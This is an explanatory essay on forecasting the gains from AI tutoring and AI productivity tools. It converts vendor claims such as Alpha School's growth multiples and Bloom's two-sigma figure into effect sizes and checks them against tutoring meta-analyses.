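# Calibrating forecasts of AI-driven productivity gains against the tutoring evidence

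## Effect sizes, speedups and what a forecast needs from them

An AI tutor is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to teach by conversation. It explains material, sets problems and answers questions. People who promote or study such programs often describe the benefit as a multiple. Alpha School, an American private school, advertises that its students finish their academic work in two hours a day and "learn twice as fast as their peers". *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, by Kestin and colleagues, reported that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in class, and in less time. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), says only that they learned "significantly more in less time". KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, pointed out that the trial involved fewer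 than 200 undergraduates in one introductory course, so its result may not apply widely.

A school district deciding whether to buy the software, or an analyst estimating what the same technology will do for office work, can't base a forecast on "twice as fast" alone. They also need to know which test the students took, whether the AI was still available when they took it, what the comparison group was doing, and how many of the students with access used the tool.

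Tutoring is a good subject for practising this kind of forecasting because its promised benefit has been stated as a number for forty years. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom put the benefit of one-to-one tutoring at two standard deviations, the "two sigma" claim. As Paul von Hippel recounts in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, enthusiasts attached the same figure to tutoring software in 2001 and to an AI tutor in 2023. Researchers kept measuring the effects of tutoring over the same period, so claims about AI tutoring can be checked against a record that few other claims about AI have.

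### Effect size and speedup

An effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) ÷ SD

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose students without a tutor average 50 on a test with an SD of 10, and students with a tutor average 53. The effect size is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 SD. Dividing by the SD lets us compare results from tests with different scales. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) describes an experiment in which children heard a story and answered 20 questions about it. The afternoon group averaged 17.9 and the morning group 15.2, with an SD of 3.3, so the effect size was about 0.8 SD.

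If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, an effect size converts directly into percentiles. Coe gives these values:

| Effect size (SD) | Where a student who starts at the 50th percentile ends up | Chance that a random treated student outscores a random untreated one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54th | 53% |
| 0.3 | 62nd | 58% |
| 1.0 | 84th | 76% |
| 2.0 | 98th | 92% |

The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, reports the same conversion as an "improvement index", in which a gain of 0.3 SD moves an average student up 12 percentile points. Scores are sparser far from the middle, so the same gain moves a student at the 10th percentile only to about the 16th. An effect size also depends on how spread out the group's scores are. The same three-point gain is 0.3 SD among students whose scores have an SD of 10, but 0.5 SD in a selective group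 with an SD of 6.

A speedup, unlike an effect size, is how many times faster a person learns or finishes something with the tool than without it. If the tool cuts the time by a fraction *s*, the speedup is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), so a 50% cut is a speedup of 2 and an 80% cut is a speedup of 5.

To convert a speedup such as "twice as fast" to an effect size in standard deviations, a forecaster has to know how far students normally advance in a year. A student who covers a chapter in half the time and then stops has a speedup of 2 but an effect size of zero on a test of that chapter. If the student keeps studying, they will score higher, by an amount that depends on how much an ordinary hour of study adds. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) distinguishes how long students study from how much they learn in a fixed time.

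### Reading a trial

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets the tool. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, so a later gap too large to be chance is evidence that the tool caused it. Without the lottery, keen students tend to take up a new tool first, and anyone who compares users with non-users will mistake the effect of their keenness for an effect of the tool.

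Chance still plays a large part in small trials. Coe's story experiment had 19 children in each group and estimated an effect of 0.8 SD. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.5 SD, which is roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if that interval excludes zero, regardless of how large the effect is.

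A meta-analysis pools the effect sizes from many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average is steadier than any single result, but flaws in the studies carry over into it. A common concern is publication bias, where researchers and journals are more likely to publish large, significant results than null ones. This especially inflates published effects from small trials. With 19 children per group, an estimate has to exceed about 0.65 SD to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.3 SD, every significant positive result from a trial of that size is more than double that.

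The effect of assignment (also called intent-to-treat) is the average effect on everyone offered the tool, whether or not they used it. The effect on participants is the estimated effect on those who used it. Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed or forbade 211 undergraduates to use generative AI while studying an unfamiliar topic. About 70% of those allowed to use it did so, and the whole group with permission scored 0.28 SD higher than the group without it on a test taken straight afterwards without AI. If permission had no effect on students who didn't use AI, the effect on users was about 0.28 ÷ 0.70, or 0.4 SD. A district buying licences for every student should base its plans on the effect of assignment.

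The share of students who used a tool can be a poor measure of how much they used it. In a two-year school trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, 96% of students used it at some point, but half of them wrote to it on no more than about a third of their practice days (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026, *One Click Away*).

Effect sizes also depend on the test. A narrow test, usually written by the researchers, covers only what they taught the treated group. A standardised test is broad, comes from a third party, and is also taken by many students outside the study. Von Hippel cites a 1982 meta-analysis in which tutoring effects averaged 0.84 SD on narrow tests and 0.27 SD on standardised ones. Both figures can be right, since it is easier to raise a score on three weeks of new material than on years of accumulated mathematics, but someone forecasting state exam results needs the smaller one.

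With AI, the riskiest mistake is to confuse assisted performance (how well people do while the AI is available) with unaided learning (how well they do afterwards without it). Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, complain that research often blurs the two. They cite a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to measure "student learning" and found an effect of 0.7 SD, which they think probably reflects success at the immediate task.

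Experiments that measure performance both with and without AI show that gains made with it may not last once it is removed. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand high school students access to GPT-4 during maths practice. With a plain chat interface, practice grades rose by 48%, but when the researchers took the AI away, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished a board game with an average of 27 discs, compared with 22 for players without it, but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the AI. Among the assisted players, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse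 without it.

Contractor and Reyes found a more positive result. Students with AI access wrote essays that were 0.34 SD better, and the essays the same students wrote unaided a week later were still 0.24 SD better. So no standard discount converts gains in assisted scores into learning gains. The two can have opposite signs, so measuring learning requires a test without the AI.

Finally, a forecaster needs a base rate, the typical result of similar past cases, as a starting point before considering what is special about the new one. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, collected 138 randomised trials and 96 other studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The median effect on learning in the randomised trials was 0.10 SD, and a quarter of the effects were 0.01 SD or lower. An earlier review by Matthew Kraft of Brown University found the same median.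 A forecaster who knows only that a product is meant to improve education should therefore start near 0.1 SD. If the product is a form of tutoring, the starting point should be higher, because tutoring has done better than most programmes. The forecaster has to judge which past cases are similar, and should do so before seeing the vendor's figures.

### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

Forecasts of AI's effect on work are also difficult because people measure one thing and predict another. They most often confuse the time saved on one task, a worker's output, what a person learns, and the productivity of a firm or an economy, meaning what it produces from a given amount of labour and other inputs.

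Time saved on a task is the easiest gain to measure and gives the most striking numbers. In a February 2026 analysis of coding transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of between 1.5 and 13. METR treated this as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, which it thought was substantially lower.

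A worked example from METR (2026) shows how the same AI tool can produce several valid measures of productivity gain. A software engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, a speedup of 2, but doesn't speed up documents. The original day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 8 ÷ 6, or 33%. If the engineer uses the two spare hours to make four more code changes, the new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 12 ÷ 8, or 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, value has risen by 41%. METR shows that, for someone who divides their time sensibly and knows how much the AI helps, the gain in value lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new ones.

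The gap between speedup and gain in value widens as the speedup grows, because people take on work they would not have done when it took longer. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was a speedup of 3 times but a gain in value of only 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reports from volunteers, and developers in an earlier METR experiment overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points.

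Saving time need not raise output per worker. Someone who finishes early may produce more, polish the same work, or go home. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), the correlation between the time workers saved with AI and the change in their output was almost zero (0.008).

Learning is a change in the person that remains when the tool is taken away. It can contribute to later output, but working faster does not automatically produce it. Contractor and Reyes describe the results of the few studies of workers' later unaided performance as mixed. An AI drafting assistant improved later unaided performance among senior patent lawyers but not among junior ones. Developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse on a test taken without AI.

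A firm's output is limited by its slowest step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI tools together raised coding activity by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, total app use did not rise. Errors reduce the gains further. In the *Queue & AI* (2026) model, mistakes that human reviewers miss can return as rework and lengthen everyone's queue, even when the average task has become quicker.

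Economists usually estimate the gain to a whole economy by multiplying task-level figures. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by labour's share of their cost (0.57) and the average saving on that labour. For example, if AI affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% of the labour in them, the economy would gain 0.20 × 0.57 × 0.30, or about 3.4%. The saving is the weakest of these inputs. METR examines a 2025 estimate that the chatbot Claude would raise productivity by around 17% by cutting 80% of the time from tasks that make up 11% of the economy's wage bill. The 80% came from requests that people had chosen to give the chatbot. A translator may well save that much time on a paragraph pasted into Claude but far less on the rest of the job, and METR therefore considers 17% probably too high.

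These distinctions lead to a procedure for forecasting. The forecaster first converts the claim into an effect size on a named test, taken with the AI switched off. The forecaster then takes a base rate from human tutoring and checks it against computer tutors, the older software that sets problems and gives pre-written hints. The next step is to subtract a scale discount, the fall in measured effect between small trials and large programmes. The forecaster compares the result with randomised trials of AI tutors and adjusts it for how much people will actually use the tool. The forecaster turns to other kinds of work only after these steps, and checks whether each correction still applies when the AI may do the task itself instead of helping a person learn it.

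## Converting AI tutoring claims into a common unit

Since 2023, promoters of AI tutoring have described its benefit in different units. In a TED talk that year, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, presented an AI tutor as a "two sigma solution", or a gain of two standard deviations. Alpha School advertises that its students "grow 2.6 times faster than peers" on a national test. In *The Two-Hour School Day*, its co-founder MacKenzie Price says its students get through a grade's material "roughly ten times faster" than in ordinary schools.

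Other promoters report gains in years of learning. In *From chalkboards to chatbots*, World Bank staff described the result of a 2024 trial in Nigeria as "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Zoubin Ghahramani announced on 9 June 2026 that students using Google's Gemini had made 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress in eight weeks.

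The Nigerian effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, and the Sierra Leonean effect was 0.258. Khan's promise of two standard deviations was about seven times as large as either result, although "two years in six weeks" sounds more dramatic than "two sigma".

### The conversion

Students improve over a school year without any new tool. Call that ordinary improvement *g*, measured in standard deviations of test scores, and call the tool's effect size *d*. Dividing the effect by ordinary growth gives the years-of-learning conversion:

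extra years of learning = *d* ÷ *g*

A multiple like Alpha's compares a student who gains *g* + *d* in a year with one who gains only *g*:

growth multiple = (*g* + *d*) ÷ *g* = 1 + *d* ÷ *g*

For poorer countries, *g* usually comes from *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019), a World Bank working paper that puts it between 0.15 and 0.21 SD a year. Dividing 0.258 by 0.21 and by 0.15 gives Ghahramani's figures of 1.2 and 1.7 years. The Nigerian result of 0.3 SD comes to between 1.4 and 2.0 years, so "nearly two years" holds only if *g* is near the bottom of the range.

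American students' reading scores rise faster, by about 0.35 SD a year in the later elementary grades. With that denominator, 0.258 SD is worth about 0.7 of a year. The choice of *g* changes the growth multiple just as much:

| Effect size (SD) | Multiple if *g* = 0.15 | Multiple if *g* = 0.21 | Multiple if *g* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.258 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.56 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
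| 2.0 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 6.7 |

The same result can be reported as a modest effect or a striking speedup. An effect of 0.16 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 56th. Where students normally gain 0.15 SD a year, a vendor could truthfully describe this effect as learning twice as fast.

Subtracting one from a learning-speed multiple and then multiplying by *g* converts it to an effect size in standard deviations. For upper-elementary reading in the US, "twice as fast" is 0.35 SD, and 2.6 times as fast is 0.56 SD. Khan's two sigma would require students to learn nearly seven years' worth of reading in one year.

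Converting to years can also hide how uncertain a result is. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the technical report on the Sierra Leone trial, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.488 SD. With *g* between 0.15 and 0.21, that interval converts to a range from about a tenth of a year to more than three years. The published range of 1.2 to 1.7 years covers only the uncertainty about ordinary growth and leaves out the larger uncertainty about the effect.

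Until a longer trial has tested whether the gains keep accumulating, a forecaster should treat the 0.258 SD measured over eight weeks as the whole gain and not as a rate. A school year contains about five eight-week periods, so treating it as a rate would imply six to eight extra years of learning from a full year with the tutor. That calculation assumes students keep gaining at the same rate and forget nothing, which an eight-week trial can't establish.

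### Where the yearly growth figure comes from

Evans and Yuan wanted a measure that a finance minister or a rural parent could understand. Ideally, they would have used a test that scores students from every grade on a single scale, but they knew of none that covered several countries. Instead, they used surveys of adult literacy in five low- and middle-income countries and compared people with different numbers of years of schooling.

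Evans and Yuan estimated the literacy gain per year of schooling in two ways. They first averaged the difference in mean reading score between people whose completed schooling differed by one year, over grades 1 to 12. They then used a regression that also accounted for age and gender. Depending on the method, one SD of literacy corresponded to between 4.7 and 6.8 years of schooling, or 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year. Evans and Yuan don't present this as a strict causal estimate. People who stay in school longer may have been better readers anyway, which would make a year of school seem to improve reading more than it does.

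The range fits the two AI trials poorly. The Sierra Leonean students were in grades 7 and 8 and took a mathematics test aligned with their curriculum. The Nigerian test covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. Of these subjects, only English resembles what Evans and Yuan measured. It is also easier to raise scores on a curriculum-aligned test than on a broad one.

The standard deviations differ as well. Adults who left school at very different ages probably vary more in literacy than students in two neighbouring grades vary in maths. If the students' scores were half as spread out as the adults', a year of schooling would be worth 0.30 to 0.42 of the students' standard deviations, and Google's 0.258 SD would equal 0.6 to 0.9 of a year. This difference alone could therefore halve the headline estimate, though nobody has measured the true ratio.

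The trial itself could supply a better denominator. Google hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to put scores from before and after the trial on one scale, so the score gains in classrooms without Gemini show how much such students ordinarily learn in that period, as measured by that test.

Standard deviations (SD) also have a weakness, since they may not represent the same amount of learning everywhere. *How to Improve Education* (2023), from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, points out that comparing studies in SD means assuming that the gap between the median student and one at the 66th percentile is the same size in a fourth-grade maths class in Kenya as in a twelfth-grade history class in Peru. But an effect in SD comes directly from the trial's data, whereas an effect in years also depends on a growth figure taken from another source.

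### How Alpha School gets its multiple

Alpha School began in Austin, Texas, and charges $40,000 to $75,000 a year at most of its campuses. Students work through lessons on software in the morning and attend workshops in the afternoon. The company planned to have roughly 50 campuses by the fall of 2026, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*

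Alpha's growth figures come from MAP (Measures of Academic Progress), a standardised test that millions of American students take up to three times a year. MAP adjusts its questions to the student and reports scores from every grade on one scale, so it can measure growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), written by a parent who moved their family to Austin to try the school, explains the calculation. If similar students elsewhere gain 10 points in a year and an Alpha student gains 26, the Alpha student has learned 2.6 times as fast.

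Alpha's materials are inconsistent about which students the 2.6 describes. On Alpha's website, 2.6 is the average for all students. In a brochure from 2 Hour Learning, Alpha's parent company, the average is "at least 2x" and 2.6 is the figure for the top two-thirds. Price gives an average of 2.3.

Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025) allows a rough check. It lists each grade's average MAP growth from fall 2024 to spring 2025 and the growth projected from national norms. Dividing actual growth by projected growth, and weighting each grade by its number of students, gives a multiple of about 1.7 in maths, 1.6 in reading, and 2.0 in both language usage and science. These are good results, but well below 2.6. Most grades had only 11 to 23 students.

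Alpha may have used another year's results or a different norm. It could also have averaged the multiples of individual students, which tends to give a higher number. For example, if one student gains 10 points against an expected 10 and another gains 5 against an expected 1, their multiples are 1 and 5, which average 3. Together they gained 15 points against an expected 11, a multiple of about 1.4.

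Small denominators inflate the figures for whole grades too. In maths, Alpha's second-graders gained 21 points against a projected 14.9, and its eighth-graders gained 12 against 5.7. Both groups beat the projection by about six points, but the multiple is 1.4 for the younger children and 2.1 for the older ones. Growth on MAP slows with age, so the same extra learning yields a larger multiple in higher grades.

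Peter Naimoli, a data analyst with two children at Alpha, gave an extreme example of this, according to the website Live in the Future. He pointed to a high-school norm in which median growth is just 0.85 points, so a student who gains nine points counts as "10.6x". The standard deviation of growth in that norm is about 6 points. If growth follows a normal curve, about one in eleven ordinary students would gain that much without attending Alpha, and about one in five would reach the "up to 6.5x" that Alpha advertises for its best students.

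Naimoli, who says he loves the school, suggested other measures to its leaders and says they turned them down. He joked that "1.4 Sigma Learning" would not look good on a slide. That figure is not comparable with Bloom's two sigma, because it is in standard deviations of growth, which are much smaller than the standard deviations of scores that Bloom used. In Alpha's report, the standard deviation of scores is between 9 and 18 points in most grades.

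"Ten times faster" refers to study time. Price says that students need 20 to 30 hours to complete a grade level in a subject, far less time than schools normally schedule. But Alpha students also spend less time on each subject. At 25 minutes a day, a pace given in the parent's review, a student would study a subject for about 75 hours in a 180-day school year, enough for three grade levels at 25 hours each. Completing lessons is easier than retaining the material for a broad test, which may be why Price's figure for MAP growth is lower, at 2.3.

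### Who attends, and what they get

Alpha selects its students, and Dan Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?* lists its admissions rules. Applicants spend a trial day at the school, must function "within a typical range of ability and independence", and must never have been expelled or suspended for their behaviour. Price also looks for children who are "coachable" and want to attend, and she describes engaged parents as perhaps the most important factor.

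In Alpha's growth report, the 14 kindergarteners already ranked at the 99th percentile in maths in the fall, after one week of instruction. Some may have attended Alpha's pre-kindergarten, but most of that lead probably came from home.

Alpha's defenders reply that the multiple compares students with others who had the same starting score, and one argued in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that this leaves little room for selection bias. The comparison removes the advantage of starting ahead, but children with the same score in September can still differ in motivation and help from their parents, which affect how much they learn by May. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop MAP, told Scientific American that Alpha's results may reflect "who's attending the school, not the experience of the kid attending". The growth report also leaves out students who missed either test, including those who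 left during the year.

The parent reviewed the school favourably, judging that the family's children were mastering material about three times faster than their peers and guessing that the approach could work for 30% to 70% of children. But the school the parent describes differs from Alpha's marketing. Academic work took about three hours of the morning. There was one adult, called a guide, for every five students, and remote teachers coached students by video. The learning platform used no generative AI in 2024–25 and mostly sent students to existing products such as IXL, a commercial practice program. Alpha has since moved further into AI, and its staff now train models to teach.

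The reviewer thought rewards mattered at least as much as the software. At Alpha's school for gifted children, students could earn about $2 a day in school currency for completing lessons with at least 80% correct. Before moving to Austin, the family had tried IXL at home and fought over it every time. Once they attended the school, the same children asked for extra lessons during a trip to the park.

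Two other results in the review suggest that growth depends heavily on the setting. At the gifted school, average growth was five times the norm, but only five children had taken both tests and the reviewer doubted that the rate would last. In a pilot for homeschooled children, who used the same software without the guides, school setting and rewards, growth was about 1 times the norm. That is respectable for two hours' study a day, but on Alpha's own measure it is an effect of zero. The pilot wasn't randomised, so differences between the families could explain some of the gap. Still, a district that buys only the software should expect growth closer to the homeschool figure.

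### The same model without selection

Unbound Academy, a free online charter school in Arizona, opened in the fall of 2025 with Price as president of its board. Its founders promised the state that it would bring Alpha's methods to public-school students. As a charter school, it can't select students the way Alpha does. Meyer found its first-year results in a slideshow prepared for its board:

| Share of students proficient | Baseline in the application | Projected for year one | Reached | Arizona average |
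|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 34% | 60% | 10% | 34% |
| English | 40% | 65% | 28% | 42% |

Passing rates can be converted to standard deviations if scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups. In maths, the pass mark lies 0.41 SD above the state average if 34% of Arizona's students are proficient, and 1.28 SD above Unbound's average if 10% of its students are. Unbound's average was therefore about 0.87 SD below the state's in maths, and a similar calculation gives a gap of 0.38 SD in English. The projected rise in maths, from 34% to 60%, would have required a gain of about 0.67 SD in one year.

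The forecast clearly failed, but the school's effect can't be measured from these results. Meyer notes that its students may have arrived further behind than the application assumed, and the 0.87 SD gap makes this likely. Even if ordinary growth in maths were 0.5 SD a year, students who began at the state average and learned nothing would finish only 0.5 SD behind, which suggests that many of them started well below average. Proficiency rates would also not show the progress of students who improved but stayed under the pass mark.

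Unbound was in its first year, and Meyer expects better scores in its second. Besides the difference in admissions, Unbound's students worked online, and the parent's review put the planned ratio at 20 students per guide, compared with five at Alpha. Its results are therefore better evidence about a cheaper version of the model than about what would happen if Alpha's Austin campus admitted everyone.

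Alpha's best counterexample is its campus in Brownsville, Texas, where tuition is $10,000. According to the parent's review, the first students there started more than a year behind national standards, passed the national average within nine months and then improved at about twice the normal rate. However, Live in the Future reports that several families left, so an average for the students who remain could overstate the benefit for everyone who enrolled.

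Carl Hendrick, a learning scientist at Alpha, told Scientific American that many children don't get a good teacher anyway, and that software can be improved in every classroom at once. Alpha is now testing versions of its model in three public schools, two in Houston and one in Springfield, Massachusetts. If those schools assign students by lottery and publish the scores of everyone assigned, they will provide much better evidence than Alpha's growth reports.

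### Checking a new claim

A forecaster who meets a new multiple or a new number of years can work through five questions:

1. What is the unit? Convert growth multiples and years of learning to an effect size.
2. What is the denominator? The best choice is the growth of untreated students on the same test. If nobody has published it, calculate the result with a low and a high value of *g* and report both.
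3. Who is in the comparison group? A national norm is a much weaker comparison than a randomised control group.
4. Who was selected, and who left? Look for admissions rules, and for students who have a first score but no second.
5. What was the test? Check whether it was narrow or standardised, and whether the AI was switched off.

If the answers are missing, the claim gives no reason to move far from the base rate.

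## Tracing the two-sigma figure to a base rate for human tutoring

When a vendor's claim leaves the important questions unanswered, a forecaster has to start from what human tutors have achieved. The best-known estimate is still Bloom's two sigma, and influential people repeat it as settled fact. In *Academics and the People Who Don't Read Them*, Hess cites the investor Marc Andreessen, who told podcast listeners that one-on-one tutoring "reliably" produces two-sigma gains. He also cites the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg philanthropy, which set out together to raise maths proficiency by at least two standard deviations. Hess thinks most people who use the figure picked it up at conferences or from vendors and don't know where it comes from.

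To trace a figure, a forecaster finds out who measured it and how. Bloom published the two-sigma figure in a 1984 essay, drawing on the dissertations of two of his PhD students.

### From Bloom's essay to the dissertations

In "The 2 Sigma Problem", Bloom argued that most students could learn far more than they do, since an average student with a tutor could reach the 98th percentile. Schools couldn't afford a tutor for every child, so he challenged researchers to find cheaper methods that worked nearly as well. The essay's famous graph, which Sal Khan showed in his 2023 talk, places the tutored students' bell curve far to the right of the ordinary class's. Von Hippel points out in Education Next that Bloom drew the curves by hand to illustrate a two-sigma effect and didn't fit them to data.

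Bloom also listed the effects of various teaching methods, with tutoring at the top at 2.00 SD. He said he had adapted the list from a summary of meta-analyses that Herbert Walberg had published a month earlier. But in Walberg's list, which Education Next printed beside Bloom's, the figure for tutoring was 0.40 SD. Bloom kept the 0.40 further down his list and relabelled it "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring".

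Bloom's new label, which Von Hippel finds suspiciously narrow, may have been fair. The largest meta-analysis of tutoring at the time covered programmes in which schoolchildren taught other schoolchildren. If Walberg's 0.40 came from those studies, Bloom described them more accurately than Walberg did.

The 2.00 figure came from Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, the two PhD students. Bloom cited their dissertations but did not make them co-authors. Burke never published his dissertation. Other scholars have cited the journal version of Anania's 77 times, compared with almost 5,000 for Bloom's essay, so very few of the people who use the number can have looked at the experiments behind it.

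### What Anania and Burke did

Von Hippel read both dissertations expecting little and found small but well-designed experiments. Anania and Burke randomly assigned fourth-, fifth- and eighth-grade students to three kinds of teaching for three weeks. The younger students learned probability and the eighth-graders learned cartography. Anania and Burke chose these topics because the students knew nothing about them. According to No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, which draws on one of the dissertations, the course consisted of 11 lessons of 40 minutes, followed immediately by a test on the content.

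| Group | Teaching | After a low quiz score | Final test, compared with whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | A teacher with a full class | The class moved on | – |
| Mastery learning | A teacher with a full class | Feedback, more study and a new quiz | About 1.1 SD higher |
| Tutoring | A trained tutor with one to three students | Feedback, more study and a new quiz | About 2 SD higher |

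The tutored students did not attend class, whereas most tutoring programmes add sessions to ordinary lessons. A 1982 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found tutoring to be about 50% more effective when it replaced class than when it supplemented it.

The tutors were undergraduates studying education. They met the experimenter daily for a week before teaching began and learned to summarise often, ask leading questions, give many examples and praise progress. Von Hippel thinks this training may have been exceptional. Kurt VanLehn, who reviewed studies of human and computer tutors in 2011, doubted that a week's preparation had made anyone a "super tutor".

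In the passage that the blog Isegoria reproduces, VanLehn also notes that only one of the six experiments in the two dissertations used one-to-one tutoring. That experiment, Anania's third, had an effect of 1.95 SD. In the other five, each tutor taught three students at a time. All six effects were close to 2 SD, so students in groups of three seem to have done about as well as students taught alone, which is odd if individual attention was the main reason for the gains.

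### Splitting the two sigmas

The mastery-learning students had no tutor, but they did get feedback and a second quiz, and they finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary class. Von Hippel therefore attributes 1.1 SD of the two-sigma effect to testing and feedback and the remaining 0.9 SD to tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, split the same total into 1.2 and 0.8 SD.

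Bloom had played down the retests, writing that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". Anania's results contradict him. Her tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three.

Bloom's figure looks like the sum of two effects, one from testing and feedback and one from tutoring, and neither is unusual for a narrow test. Other meta-analyses put the effect of testing and feedback on such tests at 0.73 to 0.96 SD, and Cohen, Kulik and Kulik put the effect of tutoring at 0.84 SD.

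A weakness of the subtraction is that neither dissertation tested tutoring by itself, as Kulik and Fletcher note. The 0.9 SD measures what tutors added for students who would have had feedback and retests anyway. Giving feedback is a large part of a tutor's job, so tutoring without formal retests might beat an ordinary class by more than 0.9 SD.

Other differences between the groups could make 0.9 SD too high. VanLehn reports that tutored students had to score 90% on a quiz before moving on, while the mastery-learning classes needed only 80%. He thinks this alone could explain the tutors' advantage. Nintil's literature review, *On Bloom's two sigma problem*, offers some support by describing a 1990 meta-analysis of mastery learning in which stricter thresholds went with larger effects, especially above 90%. But the average effect in that analysis was only about 0.5 SD, so it would be surprising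 if raising the threshold by ten points added 0.9 SD.

The thresholds themselves are also in some doubt. Von Hippel says Anania's tutored students had to score 80% and only Burke's had to score 90%. If he is right, VanLehn's objection doesn't apply to Anania's experiments, which found the same two-sigma effect. A mastery-learning class with a 90% threshold would have settled the question, but neither Anania nor Burke ran one.

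Tutored students also had about an hour more teaching a week than the ordinary class, according to Burke. If his course had the same 11 lessons of 40 minutes, the ordinary class had under two and a half hours a week, so the tutored students had about 40% more.

### What other studies of tutoring found

Kulik and Fletcher list five earlier meta-analyses of human tutoring, by Hartley (1977), Cohen, Kulik and Kulik (1982), Mathes and Fuchs (1994), Ritter and colleagues (2009) and VanLehn (2011). Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan later published a larger one, first as a working paper, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), and then as a journal article, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024).

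| Meta-analysis | Studies | Kind of tutoring | Typical effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley | 29 | Students teaching students maths | 0.60 |
| Cohen, Kulik and Kulik | 65 | Students teaching students | 0.40 or 0.33 |
| Mathes and Fuchs | 11 | Students teaching students with mild disabilities to read | 0.36 |
| Ritter and colleagues | 24 | Adults in elementary schools | 0.30 |
| VanLehn | 10 | Human tutors, including Anania's | 0.79 |
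| Nickow and colleagues, working paper | 96 | Adults, alongside ordinary classes | 0.37 |
| Nickow and colleagues, journal article | 89 | Adults, alongside ordinary classes | 0.29 |

Later writers disagree about the 1982 result. Von Hippel gives 0.33 SD, while Kulik and Fletcher give 0.40. The higher figure is more likely to be right because Kulik co-wrote the original analysis. Von Hippel's figure may be the effect on the young tutors, whose learning the analysis also measured. The difference is small for a forecast. Only one of the 65 studies, a 1972 dissertation in which 32 students were tutored, reported a two-sigma effect.

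VanLehn's median is the highest, at 0.79 SD. It comes from only ten studies, so one extreme result can change it a lot, and it falls to 0.68 without Anania's study.

The 2024 average of 0.29 SD is the best starting point for a forecast about schools. It comes entirely from randomised trials of adult tutors. The standard error is 0.029, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.34 SD for the average across programmes. Individual programmes vary much more than that, so a new one could easily fall outside the interval.

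The average probably fell from 0.37 to 0.29 SD because the rules for choosing tests changed. According to EdCentral, which summarises education research, the published article counts only independent tests, which the programme's researchers and developers didn't write. If this is the reason, 0.29 is the better prediction for a state exam, and the lower figure doesn't mean that tutoring has become less effective.

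Loeb and Robinson mix up the two versions in *Tutoring*, pairing the published average of about 0.29 with the working paper's 96 trials.

### Getting from 0.9 to 0.29

Bloom's students and Nickow's team measured different things, but a forecaster can convert one result into the other. The 0.9 SD that von Hippel credits to tutoring comes from narrow tests. Multiplying it by the ratio of standardised-test to narrow-test effects in the 1982 meta-analysis gives an estimate for a standardised test:

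0.9 × (0.27 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.29 SD

This matches the published average exactly, to two decimal places. It illustrates how Anania and Burke could have found two sigma honestly while tutoring typically raises broad test scores by about 0.3 SD. It doesn't prove that the correction is right, because other reasonable choices give different answers:

| Assumptions | Estimate for a standardised test (SD) |
|---|---|
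| Tutoring's share is 0.9 SD, with the 1982 ratio | 0.29 |
| Tutoring's share is 0.8 SD, with the 1982 ratio | 0.26 |
| Tutoring's share is 0.9 SD, and narrow tests double the effect | 0.45 |
| Tutoring's share is 0.9 SD, with the 1982 ratio, divided by 1.5 because tutoring replaced class | 0.19 |

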